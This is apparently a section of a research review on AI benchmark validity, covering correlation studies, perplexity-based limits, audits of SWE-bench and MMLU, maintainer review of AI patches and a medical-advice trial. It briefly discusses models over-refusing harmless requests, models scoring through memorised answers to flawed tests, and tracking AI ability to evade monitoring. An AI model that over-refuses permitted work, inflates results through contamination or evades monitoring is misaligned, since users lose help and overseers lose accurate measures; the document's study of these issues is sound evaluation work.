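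If a school tested all its pupils between five and fifteen in reading, arithmetic and running, the three rankings would agree closely because age would explain most of the variation. It would still be a mistake to treat reading and running as the same ability, or to use the combined score to choose between two ten-year-olds. Similarly, a strong general factor in a sample of very different models is good evidence that the larger ones are better at most things, but much weaker evidence about how two leading models released in the same month compare.

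### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

Benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same thing should correlate highly. If benchmarks for different things correlate just as strongly, at least some of them don't measure what their names suggest. Social scientists have used this reasoning since the 1950s to check questionnaires and tests. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted it to AI and ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks.

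They first sorted the benchmarks by concept. Seventeen tested one of four capabilities, such as reasoning or knowledge, and 39 tested one of seven safety concepts, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests. They then dropped eight with unreliable rankings. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the median one, and on the other four, scores depended too much on the form of the answer. The instructions for bAbI, one of these last four, call for a one-word reply, but 52 of the benchmark's items ask for a two-step route. Forty-seven of the models scored zero on all 52.

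They calculated the rank correlation between every pair of the other 48 benchmarks. Benchmarks for the same concept should correlate strongly with each other (the convergent test) and less strongly with benchmarks for other concepts (the discriminant test).

They also ran a version of both tests on individual answers. For two benchmarks at a time, they hid 20% of the right-or-wrong results and predicted them, once from a single ability score for each model and once from a separate score for each model on each benchmark. They measured the predictions by AUC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher predicted chance of being correct than a wrong one. If separate scores predict clearly better, the two benchmarks probably measure different things.

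Safety benchmarks did badly on the convergent test. Among benchmarks for refusal, for bias and for detecting unsafe content, correlations were often close to zero or negative. Using separate abilities improved the AUC by 0.032 on average for pairs within a safety concept, compared with 0.012 within a capability. A model's rank on one refusal benchmark may therefore be a very poor guide to its rank on another. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof that the benchmarks are badly made, since a concept like safety can have several parts that need not correlate. A model might refuse every plain request for dangerous advice but comply when the user frames the request as fiction. Whichever explanation is right, "refusal" alone is not a precise enough label for a safety score.

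Capability benchmarks passed the convergent test but mostly failed the discriminant one. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks correlated about as well with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with each other, and only summarisation was distinct. In the answer-level test, fitting a separate ability for each benchmark instead of one shared ability improved the AUC by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, so the mixed pair was, if anything, more alike.

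The general factor probably explains some of this too. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove general ability before comparing concepts. Reasoning and knowledge scores might correlate less among models of equal strength. For now, though, a developer who reports high scores for both provides less independent evidence than it seems.

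Some benchmarks measure refusal of harmful requests, and others measure over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, and treating the two as separate abilities helped more than it did for any other pair of concepts (0.062). A model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal score but be useless, so anyone who reports refusal should also report over-refusal.

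The way a benchmark is scored also affected its correlations with others. Desai and colleagues fitted a regression to predict how strongly two benchmarks correlate from whether they share a concept or a scoring format. A shared format had about twice the effect of a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they divided formats only into those with a model judge and those without, the effect of a shared format was 0.526 and a shared concept no longer improved the prediction. Two benchmarks can thus correlate partly because the same kind of grader scored both.

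The most striking case is BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ-accuracy's correlations with reasoning benchmarks were, on average, 0.15 stronger than its correlations with the other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias measure that companies report when they release a commercial model. A company could therefore report a higher BBQ score with every release even if its models were only getting better at reading comprehension.

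### From commonsense benchmarks to other tasks

All the comparisons so far are between one benchmark and another. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) came closer to actual use by asking whether common-sense benchmarks predict how well models do on tasks that require common sense. They tested 23 open models on four popular benchmarks (WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA and Physical IQA), on a reworked version of each, and on eight further tasks, including tracking a character's false beliefs, recognising sarcasm and understanding indirect requests.

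The benchmarks predicted scores fairly well on two of the eight tasks, False Beliefs and TRIP, which requires keeping track of physical events in a story. For the strictest check, Gevers and Daelemans fitted a formula to five families of models and used it to predict the scores of the sixth. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain. A negative R² means predicting the average for every model would have been more accurate.

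| Task | R² for accuracy | Prediction from commonsense benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | 0.483 | Good on both measures of performance |
| TRIP | 0.451 | Good on both measures |
| Presupposition | 0.242 | Weaker, but positive on both measures |
| TimeDial | above zero | Positive for accuracy, the only usable measure |
| Implicature, Indirect Requests | not above zero | Positive only on macro-F1, which weights all answer categories equally |
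| CEI (emotions and intentions), SARC7 (sarcasm) | below zero | Worse than predicting the average |

The results are discouraging for choosing a model. On average, a model's ranks on a commonsense benchmark and on a further task differed by six places out of 23. If the two rankings were unrelated, the expected difference would be about 7.7 places. The top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task typically shared only about one model, at best.

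Choosing a benchmark by its name didn't help either. Across all the tasks, matching pairs, such as Social IQA with a social task or Physical IQA with a physical one, correlated less strongly than mismatched pairs. The reworked benchmarks, two filtered to remove problematic items and two paraphrased, predicted no better than the originals, though removing errors from a test is still worthwhile. Most ranked the models much as the originals did. The exception was WinoWhat, a paraphrased WinoGrande, which correlated with False Beliefs at 0.351, compared with 0.883 for the original.

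Some of the weak results may be noise. CEI has 31 items, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points, and no benchmark could predict such scores well. The sample of 23 models is also small for an analysis that controls for size, family and general ability at once, and none of the correlations remained statistically significant in that analysis. The study supports the modest conclusion that a commonsense score predicts results on some related tasks and not others, and that one could not have predicted which from the labels. The eight tasks are short tests with fixed answers, and real use probably differs from commonsense benchmarks even more than they do.

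### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026 the question of whether one number can stand for general ability became a question of policy. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next one. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity, or loss, over N tokens is

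L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki argues that nearly all of a model's abilities grow out of learning to predict text, so perplexity should track general progress even when nobody has thought of a test for the next ability. He published OpenAI's figures going back to GPT-3.5. He also wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until they are better able to understand and monitor their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a week later OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits of this kind, with safeguards before each step up.

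Zhang and colleagues' results give the idea some support. They measured perplexity on recent text that the models could not have seen in training. For base models, which have only learned to predict text, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted benchmark rankings after fine-tuning with an average tau of 0.78. Tau was only 0.51 for models that had already been trained further to follow instructions, and the models people use have also had a great deal of further training.

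That is close to the main objection in the reply from Anthropic. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Jared Kaplan is the company's chief science officer. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems, write code and behave as assistants. The other two drawbacks, in the summary by the Japanese news site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), are that developers can shift the number through details of training and measurement, and that a cap would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The same summary gives figures for several OpenAI models:

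| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four models but ranks third in capability. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss, but their scores on the index rose from 130 to 140.

Per-token losses are also hard to compare between models that split text differently. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models both give a certain word a probability of one quarter. A model that treats the word as one token has a loss of 1.39 per token, while a model that splits it into two tokens with a probability of one half each has a loss of 0.69 per token, although the predictions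 are equally good. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens, as Zhang and colleagues did, would fix this, but developers would still have to agree on which text to use.

A cap on perplexity would slow progress by an uncertain amount. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that open reasoning models with the same base perplexity improve on the Epoch index at 52% of the speed of the best open models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If leading closed models behaved the same way, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially if a cap left later training as the main way to improve.

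Kaplan's objections to using perplexity as the only measure are strong, but Pachocki did not quite propose that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one tracking measure among others, which seems about right. According to oaoage, Anthropic would rather track several things, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. An average of those three would be a poor warning system, because a jump in the ability to evade monitoring matters regardless of the other two.

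### Shared blind spots and hidden slices

Correlations between benchmarks across models can't reveal what all the benchmarks leave out. Nearly all the benchmarks in these studies give the model a complete question and score its answer, so they don't test what happens when a person describes the problem badly or misreads the reply. Their scores could correlate perfectly and still not predict how well the models work in use. In a randomised trial, models' scores on medical questions failed to predict how well people did with the models' help. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would have strengthened the agreement without exposing this problem.

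A high correlation can also hide one model's weakness. Suppose 20 models are ranked on a whole benchmark and on a slice of it, such as questions about drug doses for children. If the top model overall ranks tenth on the slice and the other 19 keep the same relative order, the rank correlation is still 0.93. A researcher would reasonably report that the aggregate predicts performance on dose questions very well, but a hospital that bought the top model to answer such questions would have been better off with any of nine others.

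A weakness that all the models share doesn't lower the correlation. If five models score between 74% and 92% overall and between 40% and 61% on dose questions, in the same order, the rank correlation is 1, yet the best model still gets 39% of the doses wrong. If dose questions make up 2% of the benchmark, correcting all of those mistakes would raise its aggregate score by less than a point. The hospital can trust the ranking, but it should not use any of the five models for doses. To find that out, it needs their absolute scores on its own kind of case, and Hardt says absolute scores do not carry over from one test to another.

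## Expert audits of test items and of passing answers

Two benchmarks can agree closely even if both contain wrong answer keys or unfair tests, so somebody has to read the items to find these faults. Some experts check the test itself, while others check whether answers that passed it would be good enough in real use. Much of the best evidence from both kinds of audit comes from programming, where the benchmark SWE-bench Verified was retired 18 months after its launch.

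### How OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took real bug reports and requests ("issues") from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The grader runs two sets of tests hidden from the model. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the patch fixes the issue. The other passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

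These tests come from the pull request that fixed the issue, so they were written to check one particular solution. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, in which a user complained that a function ignored a setting called "copy". After a discussion that the model can't see, the maintainers decided to add a warning that the setting was no longer used, and the test requires the exact wording of that warning. A model that fixed the reported problem sensibly would almost certainly fail the test.

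To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of them. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then rated each task from 0 to 3 for vagueness in its description and for tests that would reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings and discarded any task with a 2 or a 3. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In all, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks and chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

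Keeping the most severe of the three ratings is deliberately cautious. If each reviewer wrongly flags one good task in five, a good task has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of passing all three reviews, so the benchmark loses about half its good tasks. In return, if each reviewer misses 30% of the bad tasks, all three miss only 0.3³, or 2.7%, of them. The 2.7% figure holds only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If a fault is hard for anyone to see, three reviewers may not catch it much more often than one would.

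GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the new set. OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, most clearly in the two easiest groups, so an easier mix of tasks could explain only part of the increase. The screening therefore removed many unfair tasks. OpenAI also warned that large models had probably seen some of the tasks in their training data, since the projects are public.

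### Why OpenAI retired it

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. These reviews found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

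The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that require details the task description never mentions. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a function expects. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct patch fails if it gives the function another name. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests check for features the description doesn't ask for. One such task comes from a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three separate issues, but the task describes only one. Models often fix that issue correctly but fail the tests for the other two.

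The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that OpenAI picked because a model had trouble with them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly reported it as a share of the whole benchmark, which more than triples the known error rate. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500. The true share could be higher because the other 362 were not audited. However, o3 solved those consistently, so their tests can't be rejecting every reasonable solution, though some may be accepting bad ones. Even 16.4% is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%, reported in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

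If nobody could solve the 82 tasks without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the leading model had already scored 80.9%. Unfair tasks do little harm to a ranking if every model fails them, because they lower all the scores equally, but they do more harm when some models pass them for reasons other than skill.

### Memorised answers

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a remark that Django had perhaps added such a parameter in a later version, "around 4.1 or 4.2". The model had evidently learned this from the release notes. Evaluators use the term "contamination" for the presence of test items, or information that gives away their answers, in a model's training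 data.

To look for contamination in other companies' models too, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, original fix and tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to try to elicit these details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. One model judge rated how much task-specific information each model produced, and a second checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed the answer itself. All three models could reproduce some of the material. Claude repeated a comment from the code word for word, and Gemini gave details of both the description and the fix when given only the task's ID number.

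This is convincing evidence that all three had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points of a score come from memory. There is a rough indication for two older coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan in which models did much better on the questions most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Questions that resemble a lot of existing code may also be easier, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

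Contamination and unfair tests make each other worse. A skilled model can pass a fair task without having seen the fix, but when the tests require a function name that the description leaves out, a model that has seen the fix has a large advantage. As the leading models came to solve nearly all the fair tasks, the differences between their scores depended more on the unfair ones. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

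### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Deng and Da (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* to be a harder and more realistic test. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and some of the tasks would take a professional hours or days. According to the paper, people verified every task, and each comes with enough context to be solvable. Leading models scored below 45% at first. On the 731 public tasks, the best score then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

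In July 2026, five months after recommending the benchmark, OpenAI audited those 731 tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic filter that read the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Two separate reviews of the 286 followed. In one, AI agents inspected each project's code and ran its tests, several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed every flagged task, forming their own view from the description, the tests and the original fix before looking at the filter's analysis.

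The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. Both found tests that were too strict, descriptions that left out requirements, and descriptions that misled the model. Both also found tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The reviews differed most on this last fault, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review.

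The two counts are 27.4% and 34.1% of the 731 tasks, and OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Both percentages treat the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, although these did not get the same review. The total depends on how many faults the filter missed:

| Unflagged tasks that are broken | Total, agent-assisted review | Total, engineers |
|---|---|---|
| none | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| 5% | 30.4% | 37.1% |
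| 10% | 33.4% | 40.2% |

The filter probably missed some broken tasks. It can investigate the failures produced by tests that reject good patches, but tests that accept incomplete patches produce only passes, which look like success. However, the engineers saw only flagged tasks, which may have made them quicker to find fault. OpenAI could have checked both possibilities by mixing in 100 randomly chosen unflagged tasks without telling the engineers which they were. That would have added 500 reviews to the 1,430 they did. If the engineers had found no broken tasks among the 100, the true rate among unflagged tasks would very likely be below 4%, or about 18 tasks.

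Models can pass broken tasks. The best model's score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but by the engineers' count only 482 of the tasks are sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Tests that check too little could account for up to 69 of these. The other 36 or more had a different main fault, and the model may have guessed a hidden requirement or known it from training. Since broken tasks can raise a score as well as lower it, rescaling alone can't correct the 80.3%.

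OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Both benchmarks had passed a human check before release, but both turned out to have many faults. The label "human-verified" therefore gives little reassurance to a buyer who doesn't know what the checkers looked at.

### Errors concentrated in one subject

Faults also matter more when they cluster in particular subjects. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was for several years a standard test of language models' general knowledge. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 random questions from each subject, or 5,700 in all, and produced a corrected sample called MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors, a rate many users could accept. However, 57% of the sampled questions in virology had errors, as did more than 20% in college chemistry and in logical fallacies.

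Many of the faults came from careless copying. In some college chemistry questions, part of the question appeared as option A, and option D was missing. In virology, the most common problem was a wrong answer in the key, often for quite simple questions.

Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on all 100 virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the sound ones. Anyone comparing subjects would have concluded that language models were bad at virology, when most of the problem was in the questions. Faulty questions can therefore cause a low score on a slice, so it makes sense to read the failed items before attributing the score to the model.

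Gema and colleagues also report changes in ranking, but this evidence is weaker. In virology, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model went from 16th among more than 50 models to first among only ten after the faulty questions were removed. Within the same ten models, it went from eighth to a four-way tie for first. Only 43 questions remained, and the best and worst of the ten models differ by three answers on those.

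### Using statistics to choose what experts read

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, too many for experts to read closely. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use models' results to choose which questions experts should check. They start from the assumption behind every average score, that one number sums up how good a model is. If so, a model's chance of answering a question correctly should depend only on the model's ability and the question's difficulty, as in the formula behind the Epoch index with every slope set to 1. A better model then has a better chance on every question, so models that get one question right should do better than average on any other, and every pair of questions should be positively correlated. Truong and colleagues calculate each question's average correlation with all the others and send the questions with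 the lowest averages to experts.

A low or negative correlation means that good models do no better on the question than bad ones, or do worse. One school mathematics question asks for the cost of some popsicles and ice creams. The grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", so models lost the mark for using the price format used in the question. A safety benchmark, AIR-Bench, includes a prompt for a story with a negative stereotype of a "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" is slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds got better safety scores.

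The researchers first tried the method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which an earlier audit had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. It found these questions faster than two simpler statistics did. They then applied it to nine benchmarks and had reviewers check the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where it worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), the university's own news article, presents 84% as the success rate across all nine, but that figure comes from the best benchmark alone. The expert who reviewed GSM8K also found 16 invalid questions that the earlier audit had missed.

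In the paper's most striking example, the model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before a revision and second after it, though the revision corrected less than a tenth of the questions. Strong models get nearly all of GSM8K right, so a few lost marks can lower a model's rank by many places. The change shows that rankings on an almost solved benchmark are fragile, but it doesn't show that the old scores were off by a large amount.

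The method can also flag good questions. Models that are strong in general may do worse on a question that needs a special skill, and Truong and colleagues acknowledge that correlations can be negative when a benchmark tests several abilities. Someone who deleted the flagged questions without reading them could remove items that reveal a hidden weakness, which is a good reason to leave the decision to experts. The method can also miss a wrong answer key that the better models have memorised, because the statistics then look normal. It needs results from many different models, and the paper recommends 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations.

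Expert verdicts can also be debatable. In one GSM8K problem, a car loses value "at a constant rate of 21% per year", and the answer key subtracts 21% of the original price every year. The expert called this wrong because each year's loss should depend on the car's value at that point. That is the more natural reading, but a teacher might accept either. Most verdicts came from one or two reviewers who knew that the statistics had flagged the question, so some of the 42 faults could be matters of opinion.

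### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Correcting a benchmark's tests can make them fairer, but passing them still doesn't prove that code is correct. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* argues that no finite amount of work on a test suite can turn a pass into a general guarantee. It recommends computer-checked proofs that the code meets a formal specification. Such proofs would be an advance where somebody can write the specification, but maintainers also want code that is readable and follows the project's conventions, and these qualities are hard to specify formally.

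METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and decided whether they would accept each one into the project. The patches came from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, from 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5.

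The main comparison uses the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, and METR counted those that failed as rejected. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, without knowing who had written them. METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

Reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Without this baseline, readers would have compared the models with 100%, which the human patches did not reach either.

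METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

adjusted rate = raw rate / human baseline = 34% / 68% = 50%

A model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time has half the acceptance rate of the human patches. The human patches all pass the automatic tests, so the adjustment doesn't change the test scores. After the adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their test scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it.

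Together, the two gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and an average raw acceptance rate of about 23%, which the adjustment raises to about 33%. The maintainers therefore accepted roughly 39% of the patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human-written patches. METR concludes that about half of the passing patches would not get into the project, even allowing for the reviewers' strictness.

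### How far to trust the adjustment

The baseline comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include the resulting uncertainty. By the Wilson formula, 68% of 47 is compatible with a true rate between 54% and 80%. A raw rate of 34% could then be adjusted to between 43% and 63%, and the average gap could be from about 16 to 29 points. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than the standard error suggests, but there is clearly a gap.

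Dividing by the baseline also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch by mistake. If they accept good patches at a rate a and bad ones at a rate f, the share of good patches is

good share = (raw rate − f) / (a − f)

This is METR's formula when a is 68% and f is zero, and it converts a raw rate of 34% to 50% good patches. If maintainers accept 10% of bad patches, the same raw rate corresponds to 24 / 58, or 41%, so METR's adjustment would overstate the share of good patches.

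METR also assumes that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests, which biases its results in the opposite direction if some of those patches were valid. OpenAI's audit found dozens of tasks in the same benchmark with tests that reject valid solutions. METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. Correcting for that rate hardly changed the results. But one in 27 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 18%, and the 31 patches were not a random sample.

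Because acceptance is partly a matter of taste, METR also asked how close each patch was to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there, so this is a more forgiving standard, but the models still scored only about half as high on it as on the tests. The gap appeared in each project, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so pytest's larger gap could reflect higher project standards or just a stricter reviewer. METR found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient after seeing several patches for the same issue.

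### Reasons for rejection, and the trend

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not solve the problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were poorly written or ignored the project's conventions. A developer can tidy up poorly written code in a few minutes, but a patch that passes the tests without fixing the problem may do harm if nobody reads it closely.

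The mix of reasons for rejection varied between models in ways the test score doesn't show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to do what the issue asked. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but it did make progress, as many cases moved from failing the tests to having only poor code quality. Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models on code quality.

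METR also asked whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error is 5.5, so this could be chance. When METR kept only models that were the best when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn, the trend went the other way. METR considers the evidence for a growing gap weak.

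METR also expresses the gap as a difference in time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR estimates a horizon of about 50 minutes by the automatic tests and about 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. Few SWE-bench tasks are very short or very long, so these estimates involve some extrapolation, but a sevenfold difference is large. A forecaster who relied on the longer horizon could badly misjudge which jobs the model could finish alone.

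The study measured patches that the models finished in a single attempt. A human contributor would normally get comments from a maintainer and try again, as had already happened with the old human patches. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks that projects usually run. The tasks were small, with human fixes averaging about 17 changed lines. METR suggests that the gap makes its earlier trial, in which AI tools slowed developers down, slightly less surprising.

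The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports scores for more recent models on a benchmark whose grading criteria come from open-source maintainers. A patch that fails an essential criterion gets zero, and other patches get a weighted score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These scores can't be compared with METR's figures because they are not acceptance rates and have no human baseline. Even so, strong models still seem to fall well short of what maintainers ask for on harder tasks.

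Written criteria can also be reused, whereas METR's maintainers would have to read every new model's patches. But the result depends on how strict the criteria are. Between versions 1.1 and 2.0, Cognition raised its standards and chose larger tasks. SWE-2's score fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, and its rank fell from third to last among the six models scored on both versions. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in the results of such tests.

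### Publishing the audit with the score

An audit helps buyers only if they hear about it when they see the score. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model, unaware that OpenAI has disowned the benchmark. Ganhotra proposes that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would report how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the builders did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. It would also give a second score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

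A second score could change a buyer's decision. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, and an audit finds 82 of them faulty. Two models get these invented results:

| | All 500 tasks | 418 sound tasks | 82 faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80.0% | 83.7% | 61.0% |
| Model Y | 78.0% | 88.5% | 24.4% |

X has a higher overall score than Y, but Y does better on the valid tasks. X also scored 61% on tasks that are nearly impossible to solve fairly, so it may have memorised some of the fixes.

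OpenAI picked its 138 tasks because its own model struggled with them, which is a reasonable way to find faults. But a developer that used this method to create a cleaner subset would tend to remove tasks its own model had failed, so its score would rise more than its competitors' scores. Reviewing a random sample of tasks, or the tasks that any of several companies' models fail, would avoid this.

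Outsiders can check such choices only if they can see the verdict on each task. OpenAI released all its annotations in 2024, so anyone could look separately at, for example, the 45 tasks that would take a developer over an hour. According to Ganhotra, it did not publish the task-by-task labels from either 2026 audit. However, a public list of hidden requirements also contains hints that may end up in the next model's training data. One solution is to publish the verdicts and the types of fault, and give the details only to researchers who ask for them.

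Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding test, up from 68.5% for the previous model, without describing how it had chosen or checked the tasks. Private tasks are less likely to leak, but outsiders cannot check the score. A company could keep the tasks secret and still publish the number of reviewers, the share of tasks they rejected and the acceptance rate for human solutions.

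Most of this would cost little compared with building a benchmark, but somebody has to keep doing it after release. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers behind the statistical method, told Stanford HAI that benchmark developers' reactions had been "mixed". Most agreed that measurements should be more reliable, but many were reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

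## Randomised trials with people using the systems

An expert can judge whether a model's answer is good, but not how much it helps the person who asked. That depends on what the person tells the model, whether they act on its reply and how well they would have done without it.

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't is not enough, because they differ in other ways too. Programmers who like new tools may be faster anyway, and people who ask a chatbot about a headache may have worse headaches than those who don't. In a randomised trial, researchers decide by chance who gets the system. Other differences between the groups are then due to luck, including differences nobody thought to measure, and the estimated effect is simply

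effect = average result with the system − average result without it

A benchmark does not measure how well people would do without the model. A model that scores 95% on its own is no help if its users do no better than they would have with a search engine.

### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 and reports a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that a patient should consider.

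The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions behind their choice, until each group had given 600 responses.

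The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full text of a scenario. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the model users' odds of naming a relevant condition (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). If model users succeeded a third of the time, this implies a success rate of about 47% for the control group.

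The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, compared with 43.0% for the participants. No model's users differed significantly from the control group. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

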